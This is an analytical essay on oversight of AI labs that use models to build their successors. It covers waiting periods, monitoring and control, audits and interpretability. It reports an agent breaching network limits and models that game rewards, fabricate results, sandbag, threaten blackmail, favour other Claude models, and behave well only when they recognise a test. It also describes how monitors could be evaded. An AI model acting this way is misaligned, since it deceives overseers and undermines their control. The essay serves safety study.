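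The wait would matter more if new models became much better researchers than their predecessors, as people fear. If each model helps to build the next, every generation must take at least as long as the wait, however quickly the models work. A 90-day wait therefore allows about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait allows 26. A lab could train extra models in between with the help of older ones, but those would not benefit from the latest advance. So the rule imposes little burden while progress is ordinary, and it greatly slows rapid self-improvement if the wait is long enough. A 14-day wait would barely restrain a lab unless its generations had shrunk to a few weeks.

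### What the companies have done so far

Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period with every new model that advances the frontier. Amodei says the company may lengthen the period over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

The company also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and says that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 more are due to follow. These steps are some evidence that it is using the time as Amodei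 said companies should.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a field where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The net delay is shorter because smaller-scale work continues, which will recover some of the lost time but far from all of it, according to a footnote to the essay cited in Профиль's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*.

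Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check the 14 days, and that the company decides for itself what counts as safety work. But Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its share prospectus in October, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so it is reasonable to believe that the delay happened. The 14-day rule has no such backing yet, but an embedded evaluator could provide it by checking which jobs used the new model.

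Withholding a model from the public differs from a waiting period and does not necessarily slow the self-improvement loop. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release between February and June 2026, but its researchers were using Mythos Preview in March.

OpenAI has stopped work for longer periods in response to particular problems. In August it paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

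A wider pause followed in September. An agent that was supposed to search an offline copy of the web had found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the public internet. OpenAI permanently stopped that training run. IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* that the company also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and attacked the system again to look for other gaps.

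OpenAI explained the pause in a report that month and returned to it in November in *People must remain in control of the future*. The company says the pause served safety and security work and came "at a real competitive cost". It complains that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. Its remedy differs from Amodei's. It wants shared capability thresholds based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Under its proposal, a company could pass each threshold only after showing that its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI thinks the test at the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor the model.

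These pauses show that a leading lab can stop for weeks and remain competitive. They are weaker evidence that companies would accept a wait after every model, even when nothing has gone wrong. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) notes that every week of restraint gives rivals a chance to release something better and win over customers, investors and researchers. A legally required wait would at least spread that burden across the US companies.

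### What the White House Accord adds

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes a one-page document that sets out four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives the reports.

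The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord names no common auditor or standard method of testing.

The six companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The Accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become part of laws or regulations, according to Hindustan Times.

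None of this limits how fast a company may develop AI. A signatory could have an auditor, a board committee and excellent monitoring, and still start using each new model to develop its successor within the hour. Auditors could later check whether a company was observing a waiting period. They would need access to records of internal research, and an auditor whom the company chooses and pays may not insist on it.

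### Too little delay, or too much power

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that it leaves him nearly speechless. He imagines that once full RSI begins, Anthropic has six more generations before it can no longer stop its AI. Even if all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, the company would gain only 84 days. He suspects there would be fewer than six generations.

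Amodei answers that two weeks is a first step, and that even a short delay stops a new model from starting on the next generation immediately. He has a point, since researchers could run some important tests before the model worked on its successor. But 14 days would not gain the extra year or two he wanted. Six waits of 90 days would add 540 days, or about a year and a half, if no work went on in the meantime. If older models kept working, even six such waits would fall short, and the agency would have to use its power to extend the wait.

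Häggström also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. He wants companies on this path to stop unconditionally, so the two disagree about how rivals would respond as much as about how long to wait.

Other critics think that Amodei asks for too much. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that the plan depends entirely on the regulator. Le Pogam says that Amodei's long discussion of aligning AI never addresses how to align the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects established companies to write the rules and keep newcomers out, because they can afford the lawyers.

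The worry about newcomers applies more to the cost of testing and evaluators than to the wait itself. If a law defined "significantly greater capabilities" relative to the best existing models, a lab that was catching up would not have to wait, and the rule would mainly affect the leaders. If the law instead compared each company's new models with its own earlier ones, newcomers would face the same requirements as Anthropic with far less money.

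A careful company that obeyed the rule would still lose weeks of research, while a dishonest rival could relabel its capabilities work as safety work and carry on. Amodei's answer is to embed evaluators in the companies, so the rule would be fair only if evaluators got better access than they have had so far.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), whose author works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development. But it warns that fear of RSI could lead to rules against any use of AI to improve AI, which would harm economic growth and national security. A waiting period is fairly modest compared with such a ban, because companies could still use every model once its wait was over.

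Le Pogam's worry about the regulator is harder to dismiss. A fixed wait requires little judgement from officials, so it is less open to abuse than a power to decide whether a model is too dangerous. But Amodei would also let an agency lengthen the wait substantially, and his fifth principle would let the government block a model altogether. Congress could restrain the agency by capping extensions or letting companies appeal to a court. A tight cap, though, would make it harder for the agency to respond if 90 days proved far too short.

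## The case for monitoring and control measures

Monitoring and control measures limit what a new model can do after it joins the research, whereas a waiting period only delays the day it joins. Supporters of these measures argue that a company can use an AI researcher without first proving that it is aligned, as long as the company watches and limits it closely enough that it could do little harm even if it were misaligned.

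Monitoring and control measures are appealing because nobody yet knows how to prove that a model is aligned. A model that behaves well in a test may do so because it has recognised the test. A company can more easily establish which systems a model can reach, who must approve its code and whether anyone would notice sabotage. Within those limits, the model could do useful work, including research on how to align its successors. OpenAI considers such measures essential if nobody fully solves alignment.

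In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered both whether the model would try to cause harm and whether it could succeed. The company had only moderate confidence that the model would not try, so its argument for using the model also relied on safeguards.

### Limiting and watching a model

Restricted access reduces the damage a model could do. Anthropic trains and tests its models in isolated computing environments called sandboxes. A second employee must approve any request for access to model weights. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company has also reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to the weights, and its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default.

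People review code before it enters Anthropic's shared codebases, which contain most of the important code for developing models but only some of the research code. A Claude model also checks proposed changes for errors, security flaws and differences between what a change is supposed to do and what it does. Anthropic estimates that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those were bugs in engineers' code, so the result is weak evidence of whether the reviewer would catch deliberate sabotage.

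Anthropic uses other models to monitor what agents do inside the company, mostly after the fact. At the time of the April report, copies of Claude Opus 4.6 read most of this work, including the agents' written reasoning. Further filters picked out the most worrying cases, and researchers read about 50 of them a week. Checking after the fact can protect Anthropic only from harm that it can undo. The company can remove a flaw from training code and train again, but it cannot recall stolen weights. In August it added to its own tests a monitor that can block an attempted escape before it happens, end the task and alert a person.

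A company can also stop a training run or return to an earlier version of the model. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs that the model was learning to game its rewards. It then changed the training tasks and resumed from a version that had not learned the behaviour.

Monitors do not have to catch every act of sabotage if a misaligned model is likely to make several attempts. Anthropic supports this argument with a calculation in which a model has *n* good opportunities and independently takes each one with probability *p*. The chance that it acts exactly once is highest when *p* = 1/*n*, and for large *n* that chance is about 37%. The other 63% of the time, the model either never acts or acts at least twice.

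But the "never" cases make up more than half of that 63%. When a model with this rate acts at all, it acts only once about 58% of the time. Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to choose its rate so precisely. That is plausible, but a company should not count on a second chance to catch the model.

Outsiders have examined some of these safeguards. In its first report of this kind, in 2025, Anthropic concluded that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic's report team largely agreed with METR's review and an internal one, and saw many ways to improve the safeguards. A METR employee later spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had fixed by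 the April report.

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low in August, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many frontier models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text can help a monitor distinguish innocent from harmful motives for the same action. For example, a model that edits a test may be repairing it or trying to cheat, and its chain of thought may reveal which.

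Reinforcement learning rewards good final results, so a model learns to write reasoning that helps it produce them. If a company neither rewards nor punishes the reasoning itself, training puts little pressure on the model to disguise it.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations of how much a monitor can learn from a model's chain of thought. In some, researchers changed the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and checked whether the monitor could tell that the change had affected the model's behaviour. In others, the monitor had to identify the steps a model had used to solve a maths problem, or predict whether it had cheated on a coding task. In almost every setting, monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions and answers. But they did poorly on one test of whether models were trying to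 please the user.

Training could make a model's written reasoning less informative. If a company rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to leave out anything that looks bad. Anthropic therefore tries to avoid training on the reasoning, but in spring 2026 it found that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its training runs. Less direct pressures could have a similar effect. A limit on length encourages a model to write less, and a model may learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to earn low rewards. Larger models may also do more of their thinking in internal computations that never appear in the text.

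OpenAI found no substantial loss of monitorability during two of its frontier reinforcement learning runs. That is reassuring about training at that scale, but two runs from 2025 or earlier are weak evidence about much larger ones. OpenAI says models' reasoning is generally easy to monitor today but may not stay that way.

Keeping the reasoning readable may also cost money. OpenAI trained models with up to a hundredfold difference in pretraining computing power and found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. Using the smaller model would mean paying for more computing power and accepting slightly lower capability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". A lab in a close race has an obvious incentive to avoid both.

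### AI that does safety research

Limits on a model are more valuable if the model can help make its successors safer while the limits hold. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment from April that tested whether Claude could do this kind of safety research. The Claude agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one. The weaker model stands in for people, and the stronger one for a future model that surpasses them.

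Anthropic used two small, publicly available models and measured how much of the gap between them each training method closed:

Performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60% and the student could reach 80% by training on correct answers, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Anthropic then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy had its own sandbox and a vague starting direction, and they shared their findings on a forum. The copies proposed ideas, ran experiments and decided what to try next. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, they had recovered 97% for about $18,000.

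The comparison favours the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit their answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some gamed the scoring in ways the researchers had not predicted, and the researchers had to disqualify those entries. Still, $22 an hour is cheap for research, and the company could run many more agents at once.

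The results transferred unevenly. The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on maths tasks and 47% on coding tasks. Their second-best recovered 75% on maths but lowered performance on coding. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the score improved by only half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they applied the method badly, and they tested only one idea at this scale.

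The experiment shows that AI can already search for solutions to a well-defined safety problem much faster than people can. People chose both the problem and the score, so the experiment did not test whether AI can choose which safety problems matter. Most alignment problems lack such a clear measure of success. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty to shift from having ideas to designing evaluations that agents cannot game. They hope better weak-to-strong methods could eventually help train agents to judge vaguer research.

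*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates a different kind of safety work. Its system attacks a model to find requests that it answers unsafely, then searches for training that fixes the failures. It adopts a new version only if safety improves without making the model too much worse at following instructions or causing too many needless refusals. Otherwise it keeps the old version and stops. Across four models, a type of attack that the system had not used in training succeeded 31% of the time on average, down from 86%.

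*ReSI* keeps its search procedure and tests the same in every round, so the system cannot make its own task easier. This is a sensible design for AI that improves other AI. But *ReSI* protects a model against users who try to misuse it, and a model that refuses dangerous requests could still pursue aims of its own.

A more serious weakness of the plan to use possibly misaligned models for safety research is that a model could deliberately do the research badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic rates its monitoring as only weak protection against widespread sandbagging. It relies more on the model being unlikely to try to sandbag and on its staff not trusting the model's work too much. A result of 97% on weak-to-strong supervision leaves little room for sandbagging, but people may not be able to tell whether a model has done its best on problems with no known best score.

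### Comprehension audits

Human approval is a weak safeguard if people do not understand what they are approving. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that on Epoch AI's scale, AI can "lead" work that no one understands, as long as a person supervises and approves it. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also found that leading open-source AI projects had grown in code while receiving fewer human review comments per line.

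They propose that outside auditors test this understanding. An auditor would choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, including work done by hundreds of agents. The people responsible would then explain it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, much like a thesis defence. They could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer the questions.

At least one person would have to understand each important part of the design, how the code behaves and why the team made its choices. The team would also need to know the results well. Auditors would look for evidence that people understood the work when they approved it, and would meet the team too soon for anyone to catch up. If the team failed the audit, the company would have to pause the work and any release that depended on it, including releases for internal use. Repeated failures could force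 it to withdraw earlier releases.

Auditors would not have to examine everything. If a share *f* of the company's work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. Bodkin and colleagues give the number of audits needed:

| Share of work that would fail | For a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
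| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

A large lab could afford seventeen audits a quarter, which would almost certainly find at least one failure if 25% of its work would fail an audit. But they would also find at least one 58% of the time if only 5% would fail. Auditors would therefore need to track the failure rate over time before concluding that a lab no longer understood its research.

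A company that followed this rule strictly could not reach full RSI, because full RSI involves no human understanding. But the audits do not require people to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, beyond what experts in the field generally know, so a team could pass while its model was misaligned. The auditors would also need long-term access to the company's code and staff, and companies have so far given embedded evaluators less access than they promised.

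### When people cannot keep up

Audits can work from a sample, but a company also needs to review its everyday work. Human review has become a bottleneck for code, and in spring 2026 Anthropic ran into the same problem with its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring systems it uses to train models. It was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and its automated checks flagged problems faster than people could deal with them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed real problems as false alarms.

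In April Anthropic froze all changes to these environments for about a month. It rebuilt its review process, flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, and allowed those back only after repairs. Anthropic concedes that some flawed environments still get through.

One way to avoid such delays is to let models do more of the reviewing. But a Claude model acting as a monitor might cover for another Claude model. To check for this, Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose by methods that did not depend on the monitors' scores. They saw no sign of deliberate tampering with the scores. This is useful evidence, but people would have to keep making such checks as models took over more of the review.

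People can also review more research than they could produce. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. But this advantage is limited, especially if future agents produce ideas that people find hard to follow. Anthropic's freeze shows that a company can slow down voluntarily when its reviewers can't keep up with the work, but control measures do not force it to.

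### How long control can last

Control may stop working once models become capable enough to hide what they are doing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents pursued a second task alongside their assigned one while another model monitored them. How often the monitor noticed the second task depended on how capable it was relative to the agents. This is a problem for a company with a new frontier model, because any older model it trusts more is probably less capable.

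Anthropic's April argument already depends on the limits of its model. The company expected its monitoring to catch serious misbehaviour partly because Mythos Preview was not good enough at keeping secrets or reasoning without writing its thoughts down. It was less confident than with earlier models, partly because Mythos Preview was better at some of these skills. A safeguard that relies on such weaknesses becomes less reliable as models improve, even if the company runs it just as carefully.

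Supporters of control can reply that it only has to work until researchers, with AI's help, find a better way to make models safe. I think this is the best argument for control, but it depends on safety research advancing quickly enough. Anthropic says that alignment and security must mature faster than capabilities, and gives this as one reason to support coordinated pacing. Control measures cannot ensure this, because a company can also use the monitored models to speed up capabilities research.

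## The case for interpretability-based oversight

Control measures weaken as models get better at hiding what they do. Supporters of interpretability therefore want a check that does not depend on what a model writes or how it behaves in tests. If researchers could read a model's aims from its internal computations, a company could examine each generation before letting it help build the next, and stop a misaligned model from influencing its successor.

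Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) argued for interpretability-based checks. He compared questioning a possibly deceptive model to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, where the answer may be useful but nobody should rely on it. He wanted a "brain scan" that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. A company would scan a model, train it to correct what the scan found and scan it again, much as a doctor uses an MRI before and after treatment.

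Anthropic's goal was that interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei allowed more time for full interpretability, betting strongly that it would work on even very advanced AI within five to ten years. He also thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, so by his own estimates full interpretability could easily come too late.

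As of December 2026, the goal is still unmet. Anthropic now examines the internals of new models before release, but its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, warns that a sufficiently clever model might fool the alignment assessment. Published audits find many deliberately planted problems but miss too many others to be reliable.

### Reading and changing activations

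A language model turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, which it recalculates at every layer of its network. These numbers, called activations, contain information that the model may never put into text.

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one kind of information in a model's activations. To build one for evaluation awareness, researchers would run the model on test scenarios and ordinary requests and record its activations at one layer. They would then fit weights that give the tests high scores and the ordinary requests low ones, and check the probe on new examples. If an activation had only two numbers and the weights were 2 and −1, a test with the activation (3, 1) would score 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, and an ordinary request with the activation (1, 4) would score 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2.

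Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that probes are a "really boring technique" that works. But a probe finds only what its builders look for. A high score shows that the model's activations contain the information, but the model may not be using it. The probe might also have learned to detect something that merely accompanies tests, such as artificial-sounding names.

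Sparse autoencoders let researchers search without choosing a concept in advance. They are a response to superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them, so that most single neurons respond to a jumble of ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of features, which are directions in the activations that tend to match one concept each. It then rebuilds every activation from a few of them. Training minimises

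‖*h* − Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ‖² + λ Σ |*f*ᵢ|

where *h* is the activation, *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, *f*ᵢ is how active that feature is, and λ sets the penalty for using features.

Suppose the dictionary contains "bridge" at (1, 0), "fog" at (0, 1) and "San Francisco" at (0.7, 0.7). Either 2.1 units each of "bridge" and "fog" or 3 units of "San Francisco" rebuild the activation (2.1, 2.1) exactly. The penalty is 4.2λ for the first combination and 3λ for the second, so the autoencoder uses "San Francisco". In practice, features start without names, and people or other models name them by reading the texts that activate them most.

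Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would mean the search had found at most about 3% of them. The names given to features can also mislead. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview, lists features such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", but such a feature could also be active while a model writes a spy story.

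Researchers test whether a feature affects behaviour by steering, which means replacing the activation *h* with *h* + α*d*, where *d* is the feature's direction, and comparing the model's answers. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Such a result is much better evidence of what a feature does than its name is, provided that an equally large change in an unrelated direction does not have the same effect.

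Researchers can also trace circuits, in which features act on one another. When Claude names the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". By April 2025 Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits by hand and expected a model to contain millions.

### Searching for planted aims

Researchers use auditing games to measure how well these methods work. A "red team" trains a model to have a hidden aim, and a "blue team" tries to find it. In Anthropic's 2025 exercise, three of four blue teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Those three could study the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model.

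Access clearly mattered, but the exercise could not show how much of the advantage came from the model's internals, because the training data alone might have revealed the aim. With full RSI, an earlier model would have produced much of that data, perhaps more than any person could search.

Four teams and one model are also too few to measure reliability. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They taught the behaviours in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

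An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the investigator could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Also have a helper model write many passages for it to continue | 58.0% |
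| Also have a helper write many prompts that make it predict the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Also have a helper write many openings for its answers | 51.6% |
| Also steer its activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not use the models' internals. Tools that used them helped on some of the easier models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Sometimes a tool produced useful evidence, but the investigator ignored it, failed to separate it from noise or drew the wrong conclusion.

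A stronger investigator might make better use of the tools, so these figures may understate what the tools can do at the end of 2026. But the benchmark was generous in other ways, because the investigator had ten guesses and knew that every model had a hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore did not measure how often it would accuse a harmless model, or whether it could recognise one. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether success on planted behaviours carries over to those that arise naturally.

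*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a much cleaner result. Its researchers planted three aims in two models: promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's epicycles and inserting support for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They subtracted the part of each activation that features from a panel of reference models could explain, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the remainder. The features they found were on average 5 to 22 times as active in text that showed the aim as in control text. Suppressing these features reduced the rate at which the aims appeared from 100% to zero, and the control answers stayed free of the aims.

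This is good evidence that the researchers found what produced the behaviour. But they already knew which prompts would bring out each aim, and they trained a separate autoencoder for each one. An auditor clearing a real model would know neither the aim nor what triggers it.

### Models that recognise a test

To find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, interpretability researchers can look for that recognition in the activations, suppress it and see whether the behaviour gets worse. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) has a section on evaluation awareness. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited the company's work on the subject as a case where simple steering did better than more complex methods.

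Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) describes internal patterns, each linked to a word, that let Claude consider a concept without writing it down. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was hiding an affair. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку* reports that the model never blackmailed the executive, but that the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it answered. When researchers switched these patterns off, the model sometimes threatened to reveal the affair.

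The scenario was fake, so the researchers had forced the model out of a correct belief and into a state that might never occur in normal use. Although the experiment cannot show how often Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail a real executive, it shows that the model's perfect score depended partly on recognising the test. A company that looked only at behaviour would have missed this.

The same method produced a result more directly relevant to RSI. In a model that Anthropic had trained to sabotage code, the patterns for "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" were active even during ordinary requests. An auditor might therefore detect such a model without first provoking sabotage, although the tendency to sabotage was also planted in this case.

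Natural language autoencoders make unspoken recognition easier to read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study. The first learns to describe an activation in words, and the second learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both receive a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original.

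Anthropic used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In a similar blackmail test, the model refused on ethical grounds and never mentioned a test, but one decoded activation read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the model internally recognized the test more than 5% of the time in ten of 16 evaluations. In most of them, it almost never voiced such suspicions.

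*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the Mythos Preview findings, reports that in about 29% of transcripts the model privately considered that it might be in a test. Suppressing this awareness made Mythos Preview behave slightly worse in April 2026, and it increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models.

Newer models recognise tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of that model's audit transcripts, an AI judge linked a substantive choice by the model to its internal awareness of being tested. The figure was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. The 29% for Mythos Preview is not comparable because it also included suspicions that had no effect on a choice.

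cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, in direction or in size. The direction is not obvious. In some transcripts from Mythos 5.1, the model internally treated its environment as fake and took an unauthorised action anyway, so a test can also make a model look worse than it is.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, took forbidden shortcuts in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it. When peralice added a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days on one very artificial task and calls the results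 tentative.

Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour by the 5.2 models in high-stakes situations as low. It also conceded that the models often suspect they are being tested, which makes them harder to predict in real use, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic wrote in a risk report, covered in Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, that models may recognise tests even more consistently than researchers believe. If so, researchers who suppress the patterns they know about may leave others in place.

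### AI that investigates AI

Nobody can read 30 million features by hand, let alone repeat this for every new model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI can do much of this work. One model reads the texts that most activate a feature and proposes an explanation, such as "Python code that reads or writes files". Another uses the explanation to predict how active the feature will be on new texts. If the predictions closely match the real activations, the system keeps the explanation. Otherwise it tries again.

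More recent systems carry out whole investigations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents a natural language autoencoder and asked them to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than those with other tools, and they could succeed without the model's training data, which the successful teams in 2025 had. This is one of the most encouraging results of 2026, because auditors may not have that data in a fast self-improvement loop.

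Anthropic has used such an investigator on real models. For Mythos 5.1, a Claude agent with a natural language autoencoder read transcripts and looked for places where the model's internal state differed from what it had written. Claude grouped the findings into ten patterns, and people reviewed them. In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second version "wins decisively" in its runs, although it could not run code. The decoded activations described the passage as a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary".

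A research model that knowingly invents results is a serious problem for recursive self-improvement, so a tool that can expose one is already useful. An earlier analysis of Mythos 5, which Anthropic reported in June 2026, also indicated that the model knew it was breaking rules while it took reckless actions for a user. Anthropic did not think any of the ten patterns pointed to significant misalignment in Mythos 5.1.

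However, this check had two gaps as a way to clear the model. The investigator read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so the check would have missed a model that had never done anything suspicious. The activations also came from an early version of the model, so they would not have shown any problem that arose later in training.

Using AI to judge AI creates further risks. A natural language autoencoder begins as two copies of the model it is used to examine, and its training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truth. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code in which a harmless-looking sentence carries the information needed for reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies against independent methods, but this offers reassurance only about those cases.

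Claude may also be lenient towards other Claude models. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, sometimes telling it that another Claude had produced them and sometimes that another company's model had. It graded the transcripts attributed to Claude more leniently by 0.1 points out of 10. A bias of that size would rarely change a verdict. But the experiment measured ordinary favouritism, and a model deliberately protecting a successor might not show its leniency in such a test.

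Barez and colleagues worry more about unintended errors. A single model that explains every feature can repeat the same mistake in all its explanations. If people use its findings to improve the next model, and that model does the next round of interpretability, the mistakes can compound while the scores keep rising. This feedback is particularly dangerous in recursive self-improvement, where the interpreting model and the model it examines may both descend from the same flawed system.

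The proposed remedy includes having several different models explain the same features and testing some of the explanations by changing the activations. Researchers would also plant features designed to mislead the system, test it on mechanisms people already understand and publish its error rate. Human experts would review a random sample of the explanations, perhaps 5%, without knowing which ones the automated checks had flagged.

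These are sensible precautions, but human review of 5% of explanations would not scale, since for 30 million features it would mean checking 1.5 million. Reviewers could estimate the overall error rate from a few thousand, but they would be unlikely to find a single important feature that had been wrongly explained. Known-answer tests look more promising because people can create each test once and reuse it on every new investigator.

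### Nanda's objection

In May 2025, Nanda rejected his earlier view that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards (*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda 2025). He thinks that people who rightly distrust behavioural tests don't demand the same rigour of interpretability, which has equally fundamental problems. Superposition makes activations hard to separate into concepts, and the best tools introduce errors of their own.

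It is also very hard to prove that a model lacks a particular mechanism, such as a circuit for deception. Researchers learn something definite if they find one, but if they don't, they may have missed it. Nobody knows how much of a model they would need to understand before failing to find one counted as evidence that none exists. Nanda does not expect any current line of research, with or without interpretability, to produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence.

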